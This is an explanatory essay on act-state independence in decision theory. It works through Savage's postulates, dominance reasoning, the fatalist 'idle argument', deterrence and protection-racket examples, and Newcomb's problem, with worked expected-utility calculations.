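# Act-state independence in decision theory

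## Acts, states and outcomes, and where the independence assumption enters

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that affects the result. Its standard version scores each option by its possible results, weighting each result by its probability, and recommends the option with the highest score. To do this, the theorist separates the option the agent picks (the act) from the circumstances that help determine its result (the state). Act-state independence is the assumption that the act makes no difference to the state. The assumption is easy to miss, partly because it holds in most of the standard examples.

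An *act* is an option the agent can choose. A *state* is one of the ways the world might be, and an *outcome* is what results from an act in a state, described as fully as the agent cares about. The states must form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them obtains. "Rain" and "dry" form a partition of today's weather; "rain" and "wind" do not, since a day can bring both or neither. Titelbaum, in the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

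| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

A table like this is a decision matrix. The rows are acts, the columns are states, and each cell stands for an outcome. The numbers are *utilities*, which measure how much the agent values each outcome. Walking around wet is bad, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a nuisance, and she is equally content with the other two outcomes. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so doubling every entry or adding five to all of them doesn't change which act comes out best.

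She also has *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Say her credence in rain is 0.30, so her credence in a dry day is 0.70. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by her credences:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

Here P(s) is her credence in state s, u(a, s) is the utility of what act a leads to in s, and the sum runs over every state in the partition. For the umbrella:

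EU(take) = 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.7

EU(leave) = 0.30 × (−10) + 0.70 × 0 = −3

So she should take it, even though she thinks the day will probably stay dry. Leaving it behind would be the better choice only if she were more than 10/11 (about 91%) confident of a dry day.

Both lines of that calculation use the same probability of rain, 0.30. We can state the assumption behind this using *conditional probability*. The probability of s given a, written P(s | a), is P(s and a) divided by P(a), provided P(a) is not zero. Her credence in rain is 0.30 both given that she takes the umbrella and given that she leaves it, because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor gives her new evidence about the weather.

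Suppose instead that she is deciding whether to walk home at five or at six, with a storm on its way, and her only worry is getting wet. Her states are "it rains on my walk" and "my walk stays dry". Her credence in rain is 0.1 given that she leaves at five and 0.6 given that she leaves at six. If she is evenly undecided about when to leave, her overall credence in rain, P(rain), is 0.35, which is too high for the five o'clock walk and too low for the six o'clock one. Using 0.35 in both rows would treat her chance of getting wet as the same whenever she leaves.

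### Savage's framework

The umbrella calculation took credences and utilities as given. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, started instead from preferences. He asked what an agent's preferences between acts would have to be like for us to describe her as maximising expected utility. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, report that his answer is regarded as "the crowning glory of decision theory", and most later work either uses it or disputes it.

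Savage defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function from states to outcomes, a rule that attaches one outcome to each state. Savage's example is a cook with five good eggs already in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl is the function that attaches "six-egg omelet" to the state in which the egg is good, and "no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed" to the state in which it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first is a different function, because its outcome in each state includes a saucer to wash. Savage counts two acts as the same act if they have the same outcome in every state.

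If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, two states are too few. Savage splits them into four, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He similarly treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of a plan that covers every contingency. This moves all of the agent's uncertainty into the states, including her uncertainty about what her acts would lead to.

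In the standard presentation, the agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes, including many acts she could never perform. Some of these are "constant acts", which give the same outcome in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage needs a constant act for every outcome but never lists this among the postulates. In the omelet case, he needs an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. They show that two constant acts are enough if we restrict the theory to acts with finitely many possible outcomes. The original theory therefore has at least one substantive premise that is not among its numbered postulates, which matters when looking for act-state independence.

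Savage proves a *representation theorem*. If the agent's preferences satisfy seven postulates, there is exactly one probability measure over sets of states, and one utility function over outcomes (leaving aside the choice of zero and unit), such that she prefers one act to another if and only if its expected utility is higher. Her preferences only have to fit together as if she calculated expected utilities, whether or not she does.

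Three of the postulates matter for what happens when acts influence states.

P2 is the formal version of what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. He illustrates the informal idea with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and so decides to buy. Under P2, if two acts have the same outcome in every state outside some event (a set of states), the agent's preference between them must not depend on what those shared outcomes are. If the umbrella matrix had a third column for snow, and she would be equally cold and miserable in snow with or without the umbrella, then how miserable she would be in snow should not affect whether she takes it.

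P3 requires that if she prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it on the supposition that any given event obtains, unless she regards the event as virtually impossible. In an apparent counterexample, someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic may prefer the bathing suit, then reverse that preference on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replies that owning a racket should not count as an outcome. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and the person's ranking of those need not change with the location.

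P4 requires that an agent's preference about which of two events to stake a prize on not depend on the prize. Savage imagines a person holding a brown egg and a white one, who will win a dollar if the egg they choose is good. If the person chooses the brown egg, Savage takes this to show that they consider it more likely to be good. This inference relies on P4, because a person who switched to the white egg when the prize dropped to a penny would not have revealed a settled opinion about which egg is more likely to be good.

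### An assumption without a number

Savage's seven postulates do not include the assumption that the agent's choice does not affect which state obtains, and his vocabulary cannot express it. Probabilities attach to events, which are sets of states. An act is a function defined on the states, so it has no probability and cannot be conditionalised on, which leaves P(s | a) undefined. The theorem supplies a single P, and the formula uses it to weight the outcomes of every act. Our walker's chance of rain depends on when she sets out, but she cannot record that fact if her only states are "rain on my walk" and "dry walk". She assumed independence when she drew up the matrix with those states, before applying any postulate.

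Many modern treatments rule such cases out in the definition of a state. The handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, by Thoma, describes states as conditions outside the agent's control. Savage's definition has no such clause. His examples of things a person might be uncertain about range from the condition of a single egg to the entire past, present and future history of the universe, which would include what the person is about to choose. Titelbaum still reads Savage as requiring acts and states to be independent. This is surely the charitable reading, but the person who sets up the problem has to make sure the requirement is met.

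Savage's method of inferring probabilities from bets also assumes that acts don't influence states. Staking a dollar on the brown egg, for example, does not change how fresh it is. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) describes a case where the assumption fails, in which a manager bets on whether her employee will get a promotion that she herself decides. A bet that pays her $100 on one outcome gives her a reason to choose that outcome, so her willingness to take the bet is a poor guide to how likely she thought the promotion was beforehand. This kind of influence can show up as violations of P2 and P3, but neither postulate states that acts and states are independent.

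Later theorists have been more open about the restriction, and Baccelli quotes two of them. Joyce, in the chapter "Decision Problems" of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), holds that Savage's framework makes sense only if the probabilities of the states do not depend on which action the decision-maker chooses. Wakker, in *Prospect Theory* (2010), requires that the decision-maker have no influence over whether the events are true, and warns that the book's techniques do not apply directly when she has such influence. Baccelli thinks Joyce's claim is too sweeping if the aim is only to describe how people bet. But I think a warning to someone using the formula to decide what to do should be at least as strong as Joyce's.

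### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

The formula EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s) depends on three separate assumptions: the act does not change the probability of the states, the state does not change the utility of an outcome, and the act has no utility apart from the outcomes it leads to. Joyce (2005), in the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, lists all three as conditions on a well-formed decision problem, and also requires outcomes to be detailed enough to settle everything the agent intrinsically cares about.

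Only the assumption about the probability of states is act-state independence. Joyce states it in terms of belief: the agent must not think she can causally influence which state obtains. Belief is the right criterion because someone who wrongly thinks she can affect the weather has the same difficulty assigning P(rain) as someone who really can. But "independent" can mean either causally independent or that the agent's credence in each state is the same given every act, and one can hold without the other.

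*State-dependent utility*, where how much an outcome is worth to the agent varies with the state, is a different problem from act-state dependence. In Joyce's example, someone with no influence over inflation can bet that it will be either 60% or 10% over the next ten years. She will end up with $500,000 if she wins and $400,000 if she loses. She may think 60% is more likely and still bet on 10%, because the extra money would buy more if prices had barely risen. An observer who inferred her credences from her bet would wrongly conclude that she thinks 10% is more likely.

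Baccelli shows that if utilities may vary with the state, an agent's preferences no longer determine her probabilities, even if she satisfies P3 and P4. In the umbrella example, an observer could assign the owner a credence of 0.60 in rain instead of 0.30, halve every utility in the rain column, and multiply every utility in the dry column by 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. Taking the umbrella would still score 0.40 × (−1.75) = −0.7, and leaving it would still score 0.60 × (−5) = −3. This rescaling preserves the expected utility of every act, so no choice she makes could show which credence is really hers. Savage's probability measure is unique only among representations that give each outcome the same utility in every state.

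An act can also matter to the agent in its own right, usually because it takes effort or she finds it unpleasant. Suppose the umbrella's owner finds carrying it embarrassing, whether or not it rains, and this lowers her utility by 3 units. Taking it then scores −3.7, so she should leave it at home, even though her credence in rain and her view of getting wet haven't changed.

The usual remedy for state-dependent utility and for acts with a utility of their own is to describe the outcomes more fully. Savage would replace "$500,000" with "$500,000 after 60% inflation" and "$500,000 after 10% inflation", and the embarrassed walker can write her embarrassment into the top row. Thoma credits Joyce with a general rule for this: if the agent would strictly prefer an outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome without it, the description is incomplete. But fuller descriptions make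 the constant acts even less plausible, because an outcome that mentions high inflation cannot occur in a state where inflation is low. They also don't make the states independent of the acts. However fully the walker describes arriving home soaked, her chance of it is 0.1 if she leaves at five and 0.6 if she leaves at six.

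## Why dominance reasoning fails when an act changes the states

One act *dominates* another if its outcome is better in every state. Choosing a dominant act relies on act-state independence just as much as the full calculation does, so it doesn't avoid the problem that arises when an act changes the chances, as the walker's departure time did. The assumption is harder to spot in dominance reasoning because the agent seems not to need to know how likely the states are, and there are no explicit probabilities to question.

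The usual example is a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the student's reasoning in words: if I am going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if I am going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so I shouldn't study. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts utilities on the same decision:

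| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Studying leaves the student 4 units worse off if she passes and 6 units worse off if she fails, so not studying dominates. All four combinations of act and outcome are possible, and nothing about the payoff table looks wrong.

But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Using each probability in its own row:

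EU(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

EU(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

So she should study, even though not studying is better in both columns.

This result depends on how much difference studying makes. Let p be her chance of passing if she studies and q her chance if she doesn't:

EU(study) = p − 8(1 − p) = 9p − 8

EU(don't study) = 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2

Studying is better when 9p − 8 > 7q − 2, or p > (7q + 6)/9. If q is 0.2, the threshold is 7.4/9, or about 0.82. If studying raised her chance of passing only to 0.8, its expected value would be −0.8, compared with −0.6 for not studying. If q is above 3/7 (about 43%), the threshold is higher than 1, so studying would be worse even if it guaranteed a pass. Not studying can therefore be the right choice, but her mistake is to conclude this without knowing p and q.

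### When dominance is safe, and when it can mislead

Suppose act a dominates act b, and each state is equally likely whichever of them the agent chooses. For a finite number of states, subtracting one expected utility from the other gives

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σₛ P(s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

Every bracket is positive, because a is better in every state. The probabilities are never negative and they add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. The sum is therefore positive, and a has the higher expected utility. This holds for any probabilities, which is why dominance is useful to someone who doesn't know how likely the states are. If the student's chance of passing were p whether or not she studied, the expected utility of not studying would be higher by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4.

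The proof works by taking P(s) as a common factor, and it breaks down if the probability of s differs between the two acts. Let P(s if a) be the probability of s if the agent does a, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That "if" could mean "given the evidence that she does a" or "as a result of her doing a". The choice between those readings matters in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box according to its forecast of her choice, but they agree in the examples here. The difference between the two acts now has two parts:

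EU(a) − EU(b) = Σₛ P(s if a) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] + Σₛ [P(s if a) − P(s if b)] u(b, s)

The first sum is positive, for the same reason as before. The second comes from the shift in probability between states and can be negative.

For the student, let a be not studying and b studying. The first sum is the effort she saves, 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6. The second is a loss of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, because not studying lowers her chance of passing by 0.7, and passing is worth 9 units more than failing once she has studied. Not studying therefore leaves her worse off by 0.7, the gap between −0.6 and 0.1. The dominance argument includes the saved effort but omits the loss from her lower chance of passing.

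A shift in probability can reverse the ranking if and only if the best outcome of the dominated act, b, is better than the worst outcome of the dominant act, a. Suppose this condition holds. Let b's best outcome occur in state s₁ and a's worst in state s₂, so that u(b, s₁) > u(a, s₂). These must be different states, because a is better than b within any one state. Now suppose s₁ is certain if the agent does b, and s₂ is certain if she does a. Then EU(b) = u(b, s₁) and EU(a) = u(a, s₂), so b has the higher expected utility. Because expected utility changes continuously with the probabilities, this remains true when these two probabilities are less than 1 but close enough to it. The student's table meets the condition, since passing after studying (1) is better than failing without studying (−2).

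If b's best outcome is no better than a's worst, no probabilities can give b a higher expected utility than a. An expected utility is an average, so EU(b) can't be higher than the utility of b's best outcome, and EU(a) can't be lower than that of a's worst. This stronger relation is called *superdominance* in discussions of Pascal's wager. If the student cared so little about failing that failing without study had a utility of 2, she could decide not to study without considering her chances of passing.

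Dominance reasoning about whether to make an effort can mislead exactly when succeeding with the effort is better than failing without it. Most decisions about effort meet this condition, because people seldom go to any trouble for a goal otherwise.

### Fatalism

The student's argument works equally well against almost any burdensome effort. If the states are "I get what I want" and "I don't," doing nothing is better in both.

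Cicero reports an early version of dominance reasoning in *On Fate* (44 BC). If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If it is your fate not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero says philosophers rightly named this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would give up all action. He adds that it can be restated without the word "fate", starting from the claim that one of the two predictions about your recovery has been true from all eternity.

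Cicero also gives a reply by Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he couldn't deny the argument's first premise. Instead he distinguished two kinds of fated event. Some are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die on that day whatever he does. Others depend on something else. Laius can't be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at the Olympic games whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such things "co-fated". A patient's recovery may be co-fated with calling the doctor, in which case the patient is fated both to call the doctor and to recover.

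In terms of a decision matrix, Chrysippus's point is that a column can be settled in advance and still depend on the row. Even if fate has already fixed whether the patient recovers, it may have done so by way of the phone call (or, in Cicero's day, the messenger). The patient doesn't know what is fated, and should still be more confident of recovering if the doctor comes. This reply leaves open whether a patient who is fated to call the doctor has any real choice about it, but it is enough to defeat the inference from "the result is fixed" to "my efforts make no difference". The inference would still hold for the day of Socrates' death if that day is simple in Chrysippus's sense, and Socrates would then have no reason to pay for anything whose only purpose is to postpone it.

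In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Dummett discusses a modern fatalist's response to someone who hears the siren during the wartime bombing of London and sets off for the air-raid shelter. The fatalist argues that either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't. If it is, precautions won't work, and if it isn't, you don't need them, so taking them is pointless.

The words "ineffective" and "superfluous" make the argument sound better than it is. Calling the precautions superfluous implies that the person would survive even out in the street, which doesn't follow from the fact that they will survive. The "survives" column also includes someone who lives because they reached the shelter in time.

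Dummett traces the fallacy to the word "if". In a weak sense of "if", a conditional is true whenever its second half is true, so "you will survive" entails "if you take no precautions, you will survive". But in the version of this sense that logicians ordinarily use, a conditional is also true whenever its first half is false. For a person who goes to the shelter, "if you take no precautions, you will die" is therefore also true. Neither conditional gives them a reason to stay outside. The fatalist needs a stronger conditional about what would happen without precautions, which "you will survive" doesn't entail.

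### Disarmament and the parked car

People can make this mistake without believing in fate. Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) develops a theory for cases where acts and states are dependent, uses the example of nuclear disarmament. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* gives a version in which a nation is choosing whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will make the same choice.

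| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

War and peace are both worse with nuclear weapons than without them, peace partly because of the risk of accidents. Disarming therefore dominates, by 50 units whether or not war occurs. But a supporter of deterrence thinks the weapons make war less likely, and might put the chance of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. The expected utility of arming is then 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and that of disarming is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30.

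This doesn't show that deterrence is a good policy. War lowers the value of either act by 100 units, and disarming is worth 50 units more than arming whether or not war occurs, so disarming is worse only if it raises the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. The supporter of deterrence thinks it raises the chance by 70 points. Someone who thought disarming would raise it from 0.1 to 0.4 would score disarming at 10 and arming at −10, and so should disarm. These two people can agree on every number in the table and disagree only about how weapons affect the chance of war. Someone who thinks weapons have no effect on that chance can properly use the dominance argument for disarmament, but supporters of deterrence dispute that belief.

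In Joyce's example in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, far less influence is enough to reverse the ranking. A driver parks in a rough neighbourhood, and a man offers to "protect" the car for $10. The driver has heard that people who refuse always come back to a smashed windscreen, while people who pay find their cars intact. A new windscreen costs $400.

| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
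|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$400 | $0 |

Refusing is $10 better in each column. If the driver cares only about money and values each dollar equally, paying is still better as long as it lowers the chance of a smashed windscreen by more than 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points. According to what the driver has heard, paying lowers that chance from 1 to 0, so paying costs $10 and refusing costs $400.

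The influence is easy to see here, because the man selling protection is the obvious suspect if anything happens to the car. Few people would find the dominance argument tempting. But it has the same form as the student's argument, and anyone who rejects it here needs a reason to accept it when the influence is less obvious.

### Savage's businessman

Savage's businessman, who would buy the property whichever candidate he knew would win, reasons the same way as the student. He is right to buy without working out who will win, because one property deal won't affect a presidential election. The probability of each result is therefore the same in both rows, and the dominance proof applies. Savage says that decisions can be settled this way "all too seldom", but he knows of almost no other principle of choice outside logic that people accept so readily.

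The businessman's reasoning would fail if the purchase could affect the vote. Suppose the property is a much-loved stadium in a closely fought state, and the buyer is a well-known Republican donor. Buying has a utility of 6 if the Republican wins and 1 if the Democrat wins, and not buying has utilities of 5 and 0. He would still buy whichever result he knew. But if news of the sale would cut the Republican's chances from 0.6 to 0.3, buying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5, while not buying has 0.6 × 5 = 3, so he should not buy.

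Savage's sure-thing principle generalizes the reasoning in the original example. In his informal statement, if a person would not prefer one act to another knowing that some event obtained, and would not prefer it knowing that the event did not obtain, then the person does not prefer it. This rule applies even if the acts can influence the event. If the event is passing the exam, the student would not prefer studying knowing that she would pass, or knowing that she would fail, so by this rule she should not prefer studying now. That is bad advice given her credences, so the informal principle is false when read as a rule for any event.

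Savage himself calls the principle "loose", but his reason is that it relies on notions of knowledge and possibility that his theory doesn't define. The formal version, P2, doesn't require act-state independence either. Jeffrey returned to the businessman in his 1982 paper *The Sure Thing Principle* and argued that the reasoning is valid only if buying the property doesn't change the probability of the election result.

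The word "knowing" is also misleading. Suppose a teacher whose forecasts are reliable tells the student that she is going to pass. If the forecast relies on the fact that she always studies, she would be foolish to stop, since stopping would remove the grounds for it. She can safely stop only if she knows that she would pass whether or not she studied. Likewise, if she is going to fail, studying is pointless only if she would fail either way. A third possibility is that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't. The businessman has no such third case, because the same candidate would win whether or not he bought the property.

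## Independence in probability and independence in causation

The businessman's purchase has no influence on the election, which makes the two causally independent, and it is no evidence about who will win, which makes them probabilistically independent. These two kinds of independence usually occur together, and so far this report has not needed to distinguish them. But an agent who gives a state the same probability in every row of her matrix needs to know which kind justifies doing so.

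### Three definitions

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook that supplied the student's utilities, distinguishes three kinds of independence. A state is *logically independent* of an act if it is possible for both to obtain, for neither to obtain, and for either to obtain without the other. The state "I study and pass" is not logically independent of studying, since it can't obtain unless the student studies.

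A state s is *probabilistically independent* of an act a if P(s | a) = P(s). When this holds for every available act, s has the same probability in every row. Probabilistic independence depends on a person's credences, so two people can disagree about it without either being mistaken. It is also symmetric, so if the act is no evidence about the state, the state is no evidence about the act.

A state is *causally independent* of an act if performing the act or not has no influence on whether the state obtains. This relation is not symmetric, because a storm can keep the walker at home but her staying at home can't stop the storm. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave a more exact definition, using conditionals about what would happen. Write A □→ S for "if A were done, S would obtain". A state S is then causally independent of the choice between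 A and B if and only if

(A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S)

That is, S would obtain under A if and only if it would obtain under B. The definition doesn't mention probability, but an agent who is certain of this independence must be equally confident that S would obtain under A and that it would obtain under B.

Passing the exam is logically independent of studying, since students who study sometimes fail and students who don't sometimes pass. But it depends probabilistically on studying, because the student's credence in passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. It also depends causally on studying. If those figures are also her credences about what would happen, she must be at least 70% confident that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't, which would make Gibbard and Harper's condition false. Her matrix therefore violates both requirements and the umbrella matrix meets both,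 so neither example can show which requirement a sound matrix must meet.

Either kind of independence can fail while the other holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence that the next will land heads but has no influence on it. An act can also influence a state without being evidence about it. Stalnaker (1980) pointed out in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, that a causal and a non-causal link between an act and a state may cancel out.

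Suppose an illness has a mild form and a severe form that patients can't tell apart, and everyone with the severe form chooses to take a certain medicine, while no one with the mild form does. The medicine raises the chance of recovery from 20% to 50% in severe cases and from 50% to 80% in mild ones. Recovery then has a probability of 0.5 among those who take it and 0.5 among those who don't. A patient who skipped the medicine because of its taste, reasoning that recovery was equally likely either way, would lower their chance of recovery by 30 percentage points.

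### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of evidence without influence is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. Last night a predictor with an excellent record predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

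| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These states are causally independent of her choice, since nothing she does now can move money into or out of the box. They are not probabilistically independent. Say she is 95% confident that the forecast is right, whichever choice she makes. Her credence that the million is there is then 0.95 if she takes one box and 0.05 if she takes both. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, and using each probability in its own row:

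EU(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

EU(both) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

If instead she uses the same credence m that the million is there for both acts, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000m and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000m + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 for any value of m, as a dominant act must be.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) weights outcomes by their probability conditional on the act, so it favours taking one box. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) weights outcomes by how likely the act is to bring them about, so it favours taking both.

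The two theories disagree even when the predictor is much less accurate. If its accuracy is p whichever choice she makes, one box scores 1,000,000p and both boxes score 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One box scores higher when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives a version that allows the accuracy to differ between the two choices. One box then scores higher when the average of the two accuracies exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Equivalently, taking one box has to raise her credence in the million by more than r, which here is a tenth of a percentage point.

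"Accuracy" here means the probability that the forecast is right, given what the player does. Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) credits Isaac Levi with noticing that this differs from the probability that she does what the predictor forecast, given the forecast. Suppose the predictor forecasts that 10 of 1,000 players will take one box and 990 will take both, and that each kind of forecast is right 90% of the time. Then 9 of the 10 take one box, but so do 99 of the 990. Only 9 of these 108 one-boxers find the million, so the predictor's accuracy for people who take one box is one in twelve.

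### The same choice with different columns

Dominance also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. She could divide them by whether the forecast is right instead of by what is in the box.

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The four payoffs are the same as before, but neither act dominates. If the predictor is 95% accurate whichever choice she makes, these states are probabilistically independent of her act. She can therefore assign 0.95 to the left column and 0.05 to the right in both rows, which again gives expected values of 950,000 and 51,000.

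But the new states are not causally independent of her choice. Whatever the forecast was, one of her acts would make it right and the other would make it wrong, so Gibbard and Harper's condition fails in every case. The accuracy of the forecast is probabilistically but not causally independent of her act, while the contents of the box are causally but not probabilistically independent of it. Telling her to use independent states doesn't settle which matrix to draw unless we say which kind of independence we mean.

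Nozick considered a rule that made probabilistic independence, rather than causal independence, the condition for using dominance. If the states were not probabilistically independent of her acts, an agent should calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities. He rejected the rule and explained why in his comments on letters from *Scientific American* readers, which Gardner published in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974.

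In Nozick's counterexample, a man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and any child of S will have it too. The gene also inclines people towards scholarly behaviour. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, whether or not he is going to die young. But choosing baseball would be evidence that T was his father and that he doesn't have the disease. Nozick calls choosing baseball for this reason "perfectly wild", because the man's career can't change who his father was.

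He concluded that dominance applies as long as the acts don't influence the states, even if the acts are evidence about the states, and that the agent should take both boxes. But he didn't think the example was enough by itself. He wrote that someone who uses a clear case to settle a difficult one must also explain why the difficult case seems less clear, and that the explanation must not give any reason for deciding the two differently.

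Schmidtz and Wright report that he found the case for one box compelling if the agent knows that the predictor is never wrong. They reply that the strength of this case depends on why the predictor is never wrong. For example, it might have no million to give and always leave the opaque box empty, and everyone might take both boxes because they have been told this. Its predictions would then all be correct, but taking one box would still be a mistake.

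In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick concluded that it would be unreasonable to be absolutely confident in any single principle for such cases. Changing the amount in the transparent box helps show why. Someone fully confident in dominance would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only a dollar. If the predictor were 95% accurate, someone fully confident in conditional probabilities would leave the transparent box behind whenever it held less than $900,000.

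### What counts as influence

If influence is the test, a definition of causal independence must identify influence correctly. Dorst (2013) argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper's definition fails to do this. Suppose someone is deciding whether to go to the zoo today and will never have another chance. The state "one year ago, I was one year away from going to the zoo" would have obtained if she went, but not if she stayed at home. The definition therefore makes a state from last year causally dependent on what she does today.

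Dorst argues that the definition also goes wrong in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is reliable in actual cases and in nearly all nearby possible ones. Then if the agent were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the opaque box would contain the million. If she were to take both, the opaque box would be empty. Its contents therefore depend on her choice by Gibbard and Harper's definition, so their version of causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

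*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a common way to imagine the act she doesn't perform. We keep history much as it was up to the choice, change as little as possible to allow for the act, and let events run on from there according to the laws of nature. The contents of the box are part of that history, so they are the same under either act. This answers Dorst's argument about the boxes, but the definition then works only if counterfactuals are read in this way. It doesn't answer the zoo example, where the description of last year already refers to today's choice. Gibbard and Harper's defenders would have to exclude such descriptions from the list of states, and it isn't obvious how to do that without using the idea of influence they set out to define.

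### The case for one box

The agent wants only money. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand, and she has no reason to think she is an exception. If she should choose the option she can expect to leave her richest, she should take one box.

Two-boxers accept the figures but deny that they show what she should do. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but that flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. The one-boxers who became millionaires took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while the two-boxers who left with $1,000 would otherwise have had nothing. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, objected that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people instead of the alternatives open to one person.

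The airline comparison isn't quite fair to one-boxers. A passenger can check her bank balance, and once she has, buying a ticket gives her no further evidence of how rich she is, so EDT gives her no reason to upgrade. The agent in Newcomb's problem can't check the box, so her choice remains strong evidence about what is in it. The comparison refutes a crude argument from group averages, but it leaves open whether the agent should go by her own conditional probabilities.

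Causal decision theorists also say that the predictor rewards irrationality, so it's no surprise that irrational people do well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, they can still recommend becoming the kind of person who takes one box, if there is time before the forecast. Changing one's character then would influence the forecast. Someone who had changed in this way would presumably go on to take one box, though that act itself would not influence the forecast.

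Some one-boxers conclude that we should judge a decision theory by how well its followers fare. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection on the subject, describes one such view, Greene's "success-first" approach. When applied to dispositions to choose, it favours one box even if both boxes are transparent. On this approach, an agent who can see a million dollars and a thousand dollars, and is free to take both, should leave the thousand. EDT doesn't have this consequence, because once she can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

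### The case for both boxes

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If it is there, taking both gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, taking both gives her $1,000 instead of nothing. If one act is better however the things she can't influence have turned out, she should choose it.

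Many of Gardner's correspondents objected that the predictor would have foreseen this argument, so anyone convinced by it would find the opaque box empty. Nozick replied that two-boxers know this, expect to leave with $1,000, and still think they should take both boxes. Another reader, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, denied that the opaque box must already be either full or empty, comparing it to an electron that doesn't definitely pass through one slit or the other. Nozick asked him to imagine that the box has a transparent back and that someone has been staring into it for a week. This doesn't seem to change what the agent should do, but it makes it very hard to believe that the contents are unsettled.

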